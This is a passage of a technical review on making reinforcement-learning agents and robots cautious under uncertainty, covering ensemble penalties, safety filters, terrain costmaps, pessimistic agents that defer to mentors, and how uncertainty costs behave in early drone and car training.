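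The penalised agent spent less time with the pole in the missing region, although nobody had told it to avoid that region. It also earned less reward, and its results varied less between runs. Radic Webster and Flach counted time in the missing region as the safety cost, so the experiment shows that the penalty keeps an agent near its data, but not that this prevented any harm.

A worst-case rule has no penalty weight, but adding networks to improve the estimate also makes the agent more cautious. If predictions follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 50 lies 2.25 below. The rule also relies on a single network's prediction, so one badly trained network can make the agent avoid a good action. Zeng and colleagues use a small version of the rule in training, taking the lower of two value estimates because learned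 values tend to be too high. They penalise unfamiliar situations separately.

### A limit and a fallback

A threshold can produce caution even when every option is unfamiliar, because the agent then has to use its fallback. The choice of threshold and fallback is therefore critical. Lütjens and colleagues object that switching to a safety controller is often abrupt and can make a vehicle's driving uncomfortable and hard to predict. They prefer a graded cost that makes the vehicle steer away before a safety controller has to intervene.

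*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a threshold method that also looks ahead. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images and predicts how the scene will change after each action. The method counts an outcome as a failure if the model classifies it as unsafe, such as a falling block, or if the uncertainty of the prediction exceeds a limit. For each state, the method then learns how close the robot would come to failure while doing its best to avoid it. If a proposed action would lead to a state where that distance would be too small, a learned fallback policy takes over, so the robot can turn back before it reaches the uncertain region.

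Seo and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimate has to cover the action as well as the state it leads to. They trained a world model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the car was steered into that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looked familiar, so a detector that checked only that state would have missed the error. They therefore measure how much an ensemble's predictions differ for each transition from one state to the next.

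Seo and colleagues set the limit with conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from held-out examples. The designers decide what share of familiar transitions the robot may wrongly flag, and the method finds a limit that should keep false alarms to that share. At 5%, a robot that makes ten decisions a second could still raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The method can't guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions will exceed the limit, because the designers have no examples of those. Seo and colleagues note that too strict a limit makes the filter overcautious, while too loose a limit lets unfamiliar transitions through. The filter detected risky situations early and steered the robot back to familiar actions in tests in simulation and on a robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm remotely.

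A threshold can also apply to the predictions themselves. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that discards a prediction when the members of its ensemble disagree by more than a preset amount. The planner then uses only the remaining predictions.

### Rough ground

Off-road vehicles and legged robots often plan on a costmap, a grid that assigns each cell a penalty for crossing it. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) combines several forms of caution in such a map for a full-size all-terrain vehicle. The vehicle learns from its own sensors how rough each kind of ground is at a given speed. It raises a cell's predicted roughness in proportion to the prediction's variance, and sets lower speed limits where it has less evidence. It treats a cell that looks unlike every known type of terrain as lethal. If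 the ride at the speed limit is smoother than expected, the vehicle gradually raises the limit.

On five laps of an off-road course, a safety driver intervened to prevent damage. Sivaprakasam and colleagues also counted the times the vehicle chose a poor route but did not need help.

| System | Uncertainty cost | Interventions | Poor choices | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | No | 23 | 7 | 4.7 |
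| Velociraptor | Yes | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.2 | Yes | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.4 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 4.4 |

Velociraptor, an earlier system trained on far more data, matched the faster version of SALON in interventions and was quicker. That version of SALON averaged 3.8 metres per second on its first lap and between 4.5 and 4.8 on the rest. Two other systems without uncertainty costs needed 19 and 22 interventions. The gap in interventions is large, but the systems also differ in what they perceive and how they learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty cost.

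Ground that is familiar to a robot at one speed can be unfamiliar at another. Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, accounted for this in a planner for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Their model predicts where the robot's feet will land from the shape of the ground ahead and the commanded velocity. Three networks, each run 20 times with dropout, give 60 predictions, and the planner turns their variance into a cost around each predicted foothold. In simulation, raising the weight on this cost moved the planned paths from short, risky routes to longer ones over ground where the predictions varied less.

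Over ten simulated runs, the average gap between the robot's expected and actual stability was 37% smaller with the uncertainty cost than with a planner that only avoided tall obstacles. Excluding one run lowers the reduction to about 22%. A planner that avoided rough ground did better than the one with the uncertainty cost in two of the ten runs. A smaller gap indicates more predictable footing, but doesn't necessarily mean fewer falls. Because the model was trained only on flat ground at constant velocity, the planner may also detour around harmless bumps.

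The map in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) stores the predicted properties of the ground and epistemic uncertainty in separate layers, and combines them only when it calculates a final score. An operator can therefore change the weight on uncertainty to make the robot more or less cautious without retraining the predictor.

### A penalty during training only

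Some systems apply the penalty only during training. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, another four-legged robot, inside a learned model of its movements. An ensemble estimated the model's uncertainty, and the policy received its usual reward minus λ times that uncertainty. With a λ of 0.5 or less, the policy exploited errors in the model and often failed to walk properly when tested. With a λ of 2 or more, it became too conservative. The finished policy maps observations directly to joint commands, so the training penalty can keep it close to movements that the model predicts well but cannot make the robot slow down when it meets unfamiliar ground.

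The driving planner of Zeng and colleagues has the same limitation. They expected it might still produce dangerous plans in unfamiliar situations, so they added a separate step that checks up to 1,500 candidate paths against safety rules and traffic law. If the optimisation that follows fails, the vehicle follows the centre of its lane at a speed set by a standard car-following formula. They tested the system in simulations built from recorded city traffic, not on a real car.

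The scale of the uncertainty estimate affects all these costs. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal model and compared its uncertainty with its actual errors in simulated data of one gait on flat ground. A hundred steps ahead, the rank correlation was 0.90, so predictions with higher uncertainty usually had larger errors. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty can still work with such an estimate if the designers tune λ by experiment, because the estimate ranks predictions well. A lower bound of one or two standard deviations would offer far less protection than it would with a well-calibrated estimate, because the estimated standard deviation is too small.

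The audit also found that the published formula subtracts a variance, while the code subtracts a standard deviation. The original work's first author confirmed that the standard deviation was intended. A disagreement of 0.1, measured as a standard deviation, is a variance of 0.01, so anyone who used the published formula with the code's value of λ would get a penalty ten times too weak.

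## How an agent can find out which action is cautious

Penalizing speed makes a robot cautious only because its designers already know that moving slowly is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) describe a method that lets an agent discover the cautious action itself. They include Kahn and colleagues' speed penalty among the methods that depend on built-in knowledge about safety, and argue that designers cannot supply such knowledge for every situation an agent may meet.

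### Preparing for the worst few of many reward models

In the first task from Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the agent sees an image and chooses one of eleven actions. In training, every image is a handwritten digit. Ten of the actions each name a digit and give a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. The eleventh always gives 0.25. The researchers call it asking for help, but the agent sees only numbered actions, and nothing marks the eleventh as safe. In the test, the agent sees clothing or letters instead of digits. The researchers defined no reward for these images and only recorded what the agent chose.

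An ordinary agent predicts the reward of each action and takes the highest. For a picture of a boot, only one of the ten digit predictions has to come out above 0.25 for the agent to ignore the help action, and one nearly always does. The cautious method works as follows:

1. The designers train 2,000 networks on the digits, each from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the reward of all eleven actions for any image.
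2. The agent starts with a random policy, which gives each action a probability.
3. It draws N of the networks and calculates what its policy would earn according to each one. It keeps the k networks with the lowest results and averages them into one pessimistic reward model.
4. For each action, it works out how much more that action would earn than the current policy under the pessimistic model, and adds the difference to a running total. The next policy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.
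5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 a hundred times with newly drawn networks.

The procedure is called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. If k equals N, the agent prepares for the average network. If k = 1 and N = 20, written 1-of-20, it prepares for the worst of twenty networks. Each round draws different networks, so one badly trained network has much less influence than it would under a plain worst-case rule.

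The agent chooses the help action because the networks all predict a similar reward for it. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues explained in the 2021 version of *Learning to Be Cautious* that training usually favours small weights. If an action has a constant reward, training can therefore shrink the weights that connect the image to that action's prediction, so that each network outputs the constant whatever the image shows. The predictions for the other ten actions still depend on the image, and they differ widely between networks when the image is unfamiliar.

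The 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of images when it was shown one piece of clothing at a time, and on 68% of letters. The ordinary agent asked for help on about 2% of the clothing images and about 1% of the letters. When the 1-of-20 policy labeled a letter as a digit, the letter was usually one that looks like a digit, such as o, s or z.

Asking for help also has to earn more than hedging. Suppose each network is certain of one digit, but the networks are split between m digits. A policy that chooses evenly among those digits earns 1/m on average, whichever network is right. With two digits that is 0.5, so help worth 0.25 is worse than hedging, and it is better only when there are at least five digits. If help is worth 0.5, three digits are enough. If it is worth 0.1, it can't beat an even spread over all ten. This simplified argument fits what Mohammedalamen and colleagues found when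 they varied the reward. Their cautious policies asked for help less often at 0.1 and almost always at 0.5.

The caution reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar images. When judging test digits one at a time, the 1-of-20 policy identified 96.87% correctly and asked for help on 2.83%, while the 10-of-10 policy identified 99.39% correctly. When help was worth 0.5, the 1-of-20 policy identified only 92.37% correctly and asked for help on the rest.

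### One image at a time, or all of them together

The 89% figure applies when the agent works out a separate policy for each image. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues had it work out one policy for all the clothing images at once, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 29% of them, the highest rate of any policy in this version of the test. On letters, the rates were between 3% and 6%.

For example, suppose there are two unfamiliar images and two networks. The first network predicts that the agent's guess will be right on the first image and wrong on the second, and the second network predicts the opposite. For either image alone, the network with the lower prediction gives guessing a reward of 0, so asking for help is better, with a reward of 0.25. Averaged over both images, each network gives guessing a reward of 0.5, so guessing is better. Over thousands of images, most of the disagreement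 between networks cancels out in this way, so the worst case is much less bad.

Both calculations are valid, but they suit different uses. Averaging over many decisions works for a sorting machine, because right guesses can make up for wrong ones. With a car or a surgical robot, one bad decision may do irreparable harm, so the designers would want the policy that treats each situation separately, and the agent would have to calculate it as each situation arises.

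### When nobody can point to the safe action

A simple detector that triggered the help action for unfamiliar images would also solve the first task, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues designed a second one without a help action. Naming the digit a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. For an image that could equally well be any digit, all ten actions have the same expected reward, −0.1, but answering 0 gains 1 or loses 0.22, while answering 9 gains 10 or loses 1.22. The cautious response is to prefer low digits, which a detector of unfamiliar images would not reveal. On images of clothing, the more pessimistic policies did choose lower digits on average. On letters, the order of the policies was the same when each had to cover all the images, but the differences were smaller.

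In a third task, the help action returns, but help is not always available, and an extra input indicates whether it is. When help is available, asking earns a reward of 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer and worse than any right one. When it isn't, asking earns −1.22, the same as the worst wrong answer. On unfamiliar images, the pessimistic policies often asked for help when it was available but never when it wasn't, choosing low digits instead, so they had learned that the cautious action depends on whether help is available.

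Caution reduced performance more in this task. When the 1-of-20 policy judged familiar digits one at a time with help available, it asked for help on 10.42% and named 84.13% correctly, compared with 99.28% for the 10-of-10 policy. Without help, the 1-of-20 policy's accuracy was 88.54%. The networks' small disagreements about ordinary digits matter more when wrong answers are penalized.

The last task requires planning over many steps. A car drives along a simulated two-lane road with a shoulder on each side, at a speed from 0 to 3. It sees two squares ahead, so at top speed it can move farther than it sees. It earns a reward of 1 for each square forwards and loses 2 for each square off the road. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is twice the car's speed. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders in training, but also on the road in the test.

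The policies that prepared for the average network kept driving at nearly full speed. The more pessimistic ones drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. The agent slowed down without the kind of speed penalty that Kahn and colleagues had to build in, because it had learned on the shoulders that collisions at higher speed bring a larger penalty, and some of the 2,000 networks generalized this to the road. An agent that had never encountered an obstacle would have had no such knowledge to generalize.

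### What a beginner has yet to learn

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using 1%, 10% or all of the 60,000 digits. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rewards of the first task, so that the agent needed many examples to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With 10% of the digits, the link between pessimism and asking for help was even stronger than with the full set. With 1%, they report, making the policy more pessimistic did not produce caution on the unfamiliar images. The networks had not yet learned that help was reliable, so its reward was as uncertain as that of any other action.

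The detailed results suggest that the effect was weak rather than absent. For the letter A, judged one image at a time, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on roughly 30% of the images after training on 1% of the data, compared with about 10% for the ordinary agent. The policy's rate was roughly 90% after training on 10% of the data and 80% after training on all of it.

A pessimistic agent will choose the cautious action only if it is already confident about how that action will turn out. This is a serious problem early in training, when the agent has had little time to learn what is safe. It is probably worse for an agent that learns by acting, which can find out how useful it is to ask for help, for example, only by asking. Designers could let such an agent practise the cautious action in harmless conditions first. Otherwise they have to build in a safe response for the early stages, which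 the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another limit is that the method covers uncertainty about rewards but assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world. Mohammedalamen and colleagues open with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes how the road looks, but it also makes the car skid, and the method cannot represent uncertainty about skidding. They note that handling that uncertainty soundly would apparently require policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, which quickly become unmanageable. Their procedure also needs a separate entry for every state and an exact evaluation of each policy, so it works only in small worlds. Even the driving task, with at most two obstacles on screen, took about 835 hours of processor time, nearly all of it to train the networks.

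### The worst case over whole worlds

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop the assumption that the agent knows how the world works. Their agent is a mathematical ideal that no one could run on a realistic task. It considers a possibly infinite list of world-models, each a complete account of how observations and rewards follow from actions. It gives each model a starting probability and updates these probabilities as it observes more.

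To choose an action, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then follows the policy whose worst case across those models is best. For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, the agent considers only the first when β = 0.5. When β = 0.95, it considers the first three, and if any of them predicts that a plan will end in disaster, the agent assumes that it will. Raising β therefore makes the agent more pessimistic.

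Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor to explore on its behalf. The mentor may be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, which means that every plan looks potentially disastrous. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

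Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E within certain limits of complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the starting probability of the true world-model, and c is the starting probability of a particular rival model divided by w. The rival model matches the real world exactly until E happens, and after that it predicts a reward of zero for ever. While E has not happened, no observation can tell the two models apart, so their probabilities stay in the same ratio. If β is high enough, the rival never drops out of the set that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or defers.

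The designers never have to describe E or even think of it. But the theorem applies to useful events as well as harmful ones, so the agent is equally reluctant to be the first to cause something good. It can still improve on the mentor by familiar means. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

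### Whether the assumptions can be met

The proof requires the true world to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter point out that a list of every computable world would make this assumption harmless, but no computer could work through it. A list short enough to use almost certainly omits the true world, so the guarantee no longer applies. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as a model for practical approximations, which might not keep its guarantees.

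Choosing β is also hard because it depends on c and w, which the designers don't know. Suppose the agent halves a model's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, and E takes 20 bits to describe. Then c is about one in a million. Even if w is as high as 0.5, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within about five billionths of 1. Events that take more bits to describe require a β even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter observe that a long period in which the mentor chooses the actions can raise w in practice, but this doesn't change c.

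The assumptions about rewards are easier to satisfy. Real rewards must stay above some minimum greater than zero, so that zero can represent disaster, and designers can usually shift the scale to arrange this. The mentor is harder to provide. It must be available whenever the agent defers, and it must not cause the catastrophe itself, because the theorem guarantees only that the agent won't cause it first. The probability of deferring eventually falls towards zero, but the proof gives no rate, so it could stay high for the agent's whole working life.

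### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) derives such a rate. The agent learns only from a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. It never learns how dangerous its own actions were. Instead of a list of worlds, it relies on local generalisation, the assumption that advice that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using advice from a situation at distance d lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, where L is a constant. If L is 2 and the distance is 0.01, that chance falls by at most 0.02.

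This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the correct action separately in each, so advice about one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Each mistake is only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up. With 10,000 sections, L equal to 1 and a million steps, an agent that has asked in few of the sections makes about 500,000 mistakes. Each carries an average risk of 0.000025, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

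The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity, so that it cannot vary arbitrarily across situations. The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action and sometimes asks the mentor at random to check its predictions. Before taking a predicted action, it measures how far the current situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor recommended that action, and asks for help if the distance is above a threshold. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the threshold is set to suit the length of the run, both the total risk added by the agent and its rate of asking approach zero as runs get longer.

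In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) improved the bound and extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent starts with no knowledge, is never reset, and may take irreversible actions. They prove that its average reward per step approaches the mentor's as the run gets longer. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them.

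A run lasts T steps, and n numbers describe each situation. In the 2024 result, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring a logarithm. In the 2025 result, it grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table applies these formulas to a million steps, with all constants set to 1.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, 2024 bound | Share of steps with a question, 2025 bound |
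|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These are upper limits on growth, so a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But they show how quickly the guarantee weakens as situations become more complex. Under the 2025 bound, halving the share of steps on which the agent asks a question takes a run 16 times as long if n is 1, and about four million times as long if n is 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a robot that compares raw images.

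A compact description of each situation would help, provided that similar descriptions mean similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a good description has to treat a spot of 3.1 millimetres as different from one of 3. Their agent needs only the distance to the nearest earlier question, not the description itself. That is still demanding, because the agent has to estimate unfamiliarity in a way that reflects danger as well as novelty.

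### Without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or have too many agents to supervise. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy, which works well in familiar situations, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 and has no lower limit, but it changes only gradually as the situation changes.

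Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent must take unfamiliarity into account from the start. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard learning algorithms start this way, by trying every action once.

They also prove that caution cannot always succeed. Suppose that every situation in a run of T steps lies at distance T from anything familiar. The policy might earn 1 every time, or it might lose about L × T on the first attempt, and the agent can't learn which is true by abstaining. An agent that never tries the policy gives up a total reward of T in the first case, and one that tries it even once risks a loss of similar size in the second. So no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks as T grows.

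Between these extremes, the algorithm's average loss does shrink if the situations come from one fixed distribution. The algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situations, which is larger for longer runs, and always abstains outside it. Inside the region, it follows the policy unless its evidence already shows that doing so is harmful. The guarantee relies on abstaining being safe everywhere, which the designers have built in, so the agent doesn't have to discover it.

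## What the uncertainty cost does in early training

Kahn and colleagues designed their uncertainty cost for the start of training, so that a robot's first collisions would happen at low speed. They measured how well this worked and how much it delayed the robot's learning.

### From slow collisions to fast flight

Training alternates between flying and learning:

1. The drone flies with its current collision model. It flies slowly where the networks disagree.
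2. It records its camera images, its commands and whether it hit anything. The program cuts each flight into short stretches and labels each one 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program adds these stretches to the data from all earlier rounds and trains the networks again on the whole collection.
4. In places that the data now cover, the networks agree more closely. The planner chooses higher speeds where they predict a clear path, and it slows down or turns away where they predict an obstacle.

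The speed can rise only gradually. In simulation, each prediction covered the next 1.2 seconds, in which a drone travels 12 centimetres at 0.1 metres per second and 60 centimetres at 0.5. A slow flight therefore reveals only obstacles that are very close, and the model has to extrapolate from slow flights to make predictions about fast ones. The loop also works only if the uncertainty starts high and falls no faster than the predictions improve.

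### The penalty weight in simulation

The simulated world contained one obstacle, a cylinder with a radius of 0.2 metres. The drone steered using only a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image, and its task was to fly forwards at 0.5 metres per second. Each training run had 20 rounds of 20 flights. Kahn and colleagues made five runs with different random seeds for each setting, and recorded the speed of every crash during training and the drone's progress towards the target speed.

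With a λ of 0, the drone came close to the target speed by the end, but it crashed at high speed while learning. With a positive λ, it crashed less often and at lower speeds. But the larger λ was, the more rounds the drone needed to approach the target speed, and with the largest values it never got there.

Each setting had only five runs, but the results kept changing in the same direction as λ increased, which is more convincing than a single comparison between a cautious drone and an ordinary one.

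### A constant in place of the uncertainty

Any rule that slows a drone makes its crashes slower, so these results alone do not show that the uncertainty estimate was useful. Kahn and colleagues therefore replaced λ times the spread of the networks' predictions with a constant, which raised the predicted chance of collision everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make training safer, and they made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced task performance.

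In the formula, adding 100 to the networks' average output gives a collision probability of almost 1, unless that average is below about −95. The planner then treats a flight into open space as no safer than a flight into the cylinder. The constant acts as a fixed speed limit that more data can't lift, whereas the spread of the networks' outputs can shrink in places that have become familiar to the drone.

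When λ was 0, raising the collision weight w did not reduce the number of crashes either, and it had no significant effect on the drone's final performance. This is probably because w multiplies the predicted probability of a collision, so raising it has little effect on the most dangerous predictions, which are wrongly close to zero.

Suppose the networks' average output is −6 for a flight that will hit the cylinder. The predicted collision probability is then 0.0025. In the simplified speed formula from the earlier example, with a target of 0.5 metres per second, the drone flies at 0.495 if the collision weight w is 4 and at 0.455 if w is 40, so raising the weight tenfold barely slows it down. If the outputs have a spread of 3 and λ is 2, the probability rises to 0.5, and the drone slows to 0.17 even when w is 4.

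Together, the two controls are good evidence that the drone was cautious in the right places and not just slow, at least in a world with a single obstacle.

### A real drone and a real car

The real quadrotor, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Training had five rounds, each with five flights from each of four starting positions, and Kahn and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times. Before training, a human pilot supplied six demonstration flights, four that went around the obstacle and two that crashed.

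With a λ of 2, the drone had far fewer crashes than with a λ of 0, especially at high speed. It also took longer to approach the target speed and was still below it when training ended. A pilot intervened whenever a crash seemed imminent, and the algorithm counted each intervention as a collision. Some of the "crashes" were therefore interventions based on a pilot's judgement, and a pilot may well take over sooner when the drone is flying fast.

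One of the runs shows that progress need not be smooth. In the first round, the drone flew slowly and did not hit the obstacle. In the second, it flew faster and hit it. In the third, it went around the obstacle at high speed.

The car experiment was a closer test of a beginner, because the car learned without demonstrations. The car was a tenth-scale model with a webcam and front switches that registered collisions. It had to drive at 1.2 metres per second in any direction, and it was allowed to crash at full speed. A complete experiment took about 15 minutes of driving. With λ set to 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with λ set to 0, and it reached comparable speeds. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision.

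Kahn and colleagues ran the car experiment only twice for each value of λ, which is too few to establish a difference of 13%. Even if λ had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that both cautious runs had fewer fast crashes than both ordinary runs. With five runs of each, as in the drone experiment, that chance would be one in 252. The number of crashes doesn't make up for the small number of runs. Suppose the ordinary car had 100 fast crashes and the cautious car 87. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about that size even if every crash were independent of the others. Crashes within a run are not independent, since they come from the same developing model.

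The car results are therefore consistent with a real benefit, no effect, or a small harm. The drone results support the claim that the penalty reduced crashes in that room, but there are too few of them to reliably estimate the size of the reduction.

### Seeking uncertainty first

Lütjens and colleagues rewarded uncertainty early in training instead of penalizing it. They raised their vehicle's weight on uncertainty linearly from −50,000 to 200 over the course of training. A negative weight acts as an exploration bonus, so the vehicle at first favored movements whose outcomes were most uncertain. They argued that an agent too averse to uncertainty would explore little and rarely find the best policy. Averaging many predictions also discourages exploration because it makes the ensemble less diverse.

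The starting weight of −50,000 is large enough to override everything else in the cost function. A collision that is certain to happen adds 25 to the cost. At the starting weight, a variance of just 0.0005 subtracts 25, and the largest possible variance subtracts 12,500. The weight increases linearly and stays negative for 99.6% of the schedule, so the vehicle explores for nearly all of that time and becomes cautious only at the very end.

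To test the schedule, Lütjens and colleagues placed a static obstacle between the vehicle and its goal. The obstacle was far from the starting point in the easy version and close to it in the hard version, where the vehicle started out heading towards it. They compared the rising weight with a constant penalty, keeping all other settings the same.

In the easy version, both vehicles learned to avoid nearly all collisions. In the hard version, the vehicle trained with the constant penalty got stuck on a policy that collided in 80% of runs. The vehicle trained with the rising weight settled on a policy with fewer collisions, averaged over five training sessions.

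Lütjens and colleagues explain that untrained networks give uninformative collision predictions, so the cost of being far from the goal drove the vehicle into the obstacle. The uncertainty penalty probably could not prevent this because the untrained networks' uncertainty was about the same for every movement. The bonus helped because it made the vehicle try movements that led away from the goal.

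The experiment shows that a penalty applied from the first round can leave an agent with more collisions than it would have had without one. It does not show that a bonus is needed, let alone one so large, because a weight that started at zero and rose slowly might have been enough.

### Where collisions cost nothing

An agent that seeks uncertainty will have collisions, and the schedule does nothing to reduce their speed. The vehicle could choose only its direction, so it could not choose to hit the obstacle slowly. In simulation this doesn't matter, and each collision provides a useful label.

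In simulation, designers can even change what happens in a collision. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes training a simulated robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. The tip of the arm can pass through a pillar and still reach the goal, but it loses 0.2 of reward for each step inside. In preliminary runs, collisions ended the attempt instead, and an arm trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars ended up colliding every time.

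The reward formula may explain this. At each step, the arm loses a small fixed amount of reward, plus more the farther it is from the goal, so a collision that ends the attempt also ends the losses. Letting the arm pass through gave it a chance to learn the rest of the task.

Collisions matter on real hardware. Kahn and colleagues needed a pilot to protect even a small drone in a room with one obstacle. A large early bonus is therefore acceptable in a simulator, or with a robot too light and slow to do damage. A vehicle could learn that way in simulation and then be used with a positive weight, as Lütjens and colleagues intended, but its networks would have learned only from simulated collisions.

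### Whether a beginner's uncertainty estimate is high

Both approaches rely on the uncertainty estimate in the first rounds, either to slow the agent down or to direct its exploration. A new agent has learned almost nothing, so the estimate should start high and fall as it learns.

In *Some Supervision Required*, Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022) tracked an estimate of epistemic uncertainty through the ordinary training of a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm in which a neural network learns the value of each action. They combined results from 150 runs with varied settings on simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the estimate started low, rose and then fell, while performance mostly improved. Two other tasks, swinging up a jointed arm and driving a weak car up a hill, showed the same pattern less clearly. In LunarLander, the estimate kept rising until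 it levelled off.

Tai and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty is low at first because a new agent meets few kinds of state and reward. In individual runs on the arm and car tasks, the uncertainty estimate jumped when the agent made an important discovery, such as reaching the top of the hill for the first time.

The uncertainty calculation offers a further explanation. It measures the difference between the network's value for an action and the reward received plus the network's discounted value for the next state. A new network usually outputs values close to zero. Suppose the pole will stay up for 20 more steps, each with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is about 18. The network predicts 0, and the calculation compares this with 1 + 0.99 × 0, which is 1. The prediction is wrong by about 18, but the measured error is only 1 because the network also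 underestimates the next state's value. The measured error can grow once the agent learns that some states are valuable.

Tai and colleagues note that their estimate is too high in practice because they calculate it from single transitions, which includes some of the environment's randomness. It is also an average over the states the agent visits. The curves therefore show how one estimator behaves, and an ensemble could behave differently.

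Ensemble disagreement can still start low for a similar reason. Designers usually give new networks small random weights, so their raw outputs are all close to zero and differ little. If the first few flights happen to be free of collisions, training pushes every network towards predicting a clear path, even in places the drone has never been, so the networks agree despite having little training data.

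The invented figures below show how this could affect the speed of Kahn and colleagues' drone. They use the earlier simplified formula, with a λ of 1, a collision weight of 4 and a target speed of 1.6 metres per second.

| Stage of training | Mean output | Spread | Collision probability | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| After a few flights without a collision | −3 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 1.28 |
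| After the first crashes, in an unfamiliar place | −2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Much later, in familiar open space | −6 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 1.57 |

The untrained drone flies slowly mainly because its networks output zero, which happens to correspond to a collision probability of one half. Disagreement between the networks contributes very little. This protection disappears after a few flights that avoid a crash by luck, and the drone speeds up before it has learned what an obstacle looks like. The uncertainty cost takes effect only after some crashes have caused the networks' predictions to differ.

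In one run, the real drone flew slowly, then crashed at a higher speed and then succeeded. That sequence would fit this account, although one run can't establish the cause. The demonstrations probably helped, because they gave the networks examples of both crashes and clear flights before the first round.

Designers can choose an estimator whose uncertainty starts high, such as a Gaussian process, whose variance is highest before it has any data. In an ensemble, they can add a different fixed random function to each network's output, large enough that the networks disagree until training corrects them. They can also impose a speed limit for the first rounds and lift it once the networks have learned from some collisions.

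### More pessimism early or late

An agent that causes no harm at the end of training may have caused a great deal earlier. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, therefore measures how far an agent exceeds its permitted safety cost, averaged over all of training. A score of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. In a task where a simulated humanoid must keep its speed within bounds, every method met the limit at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

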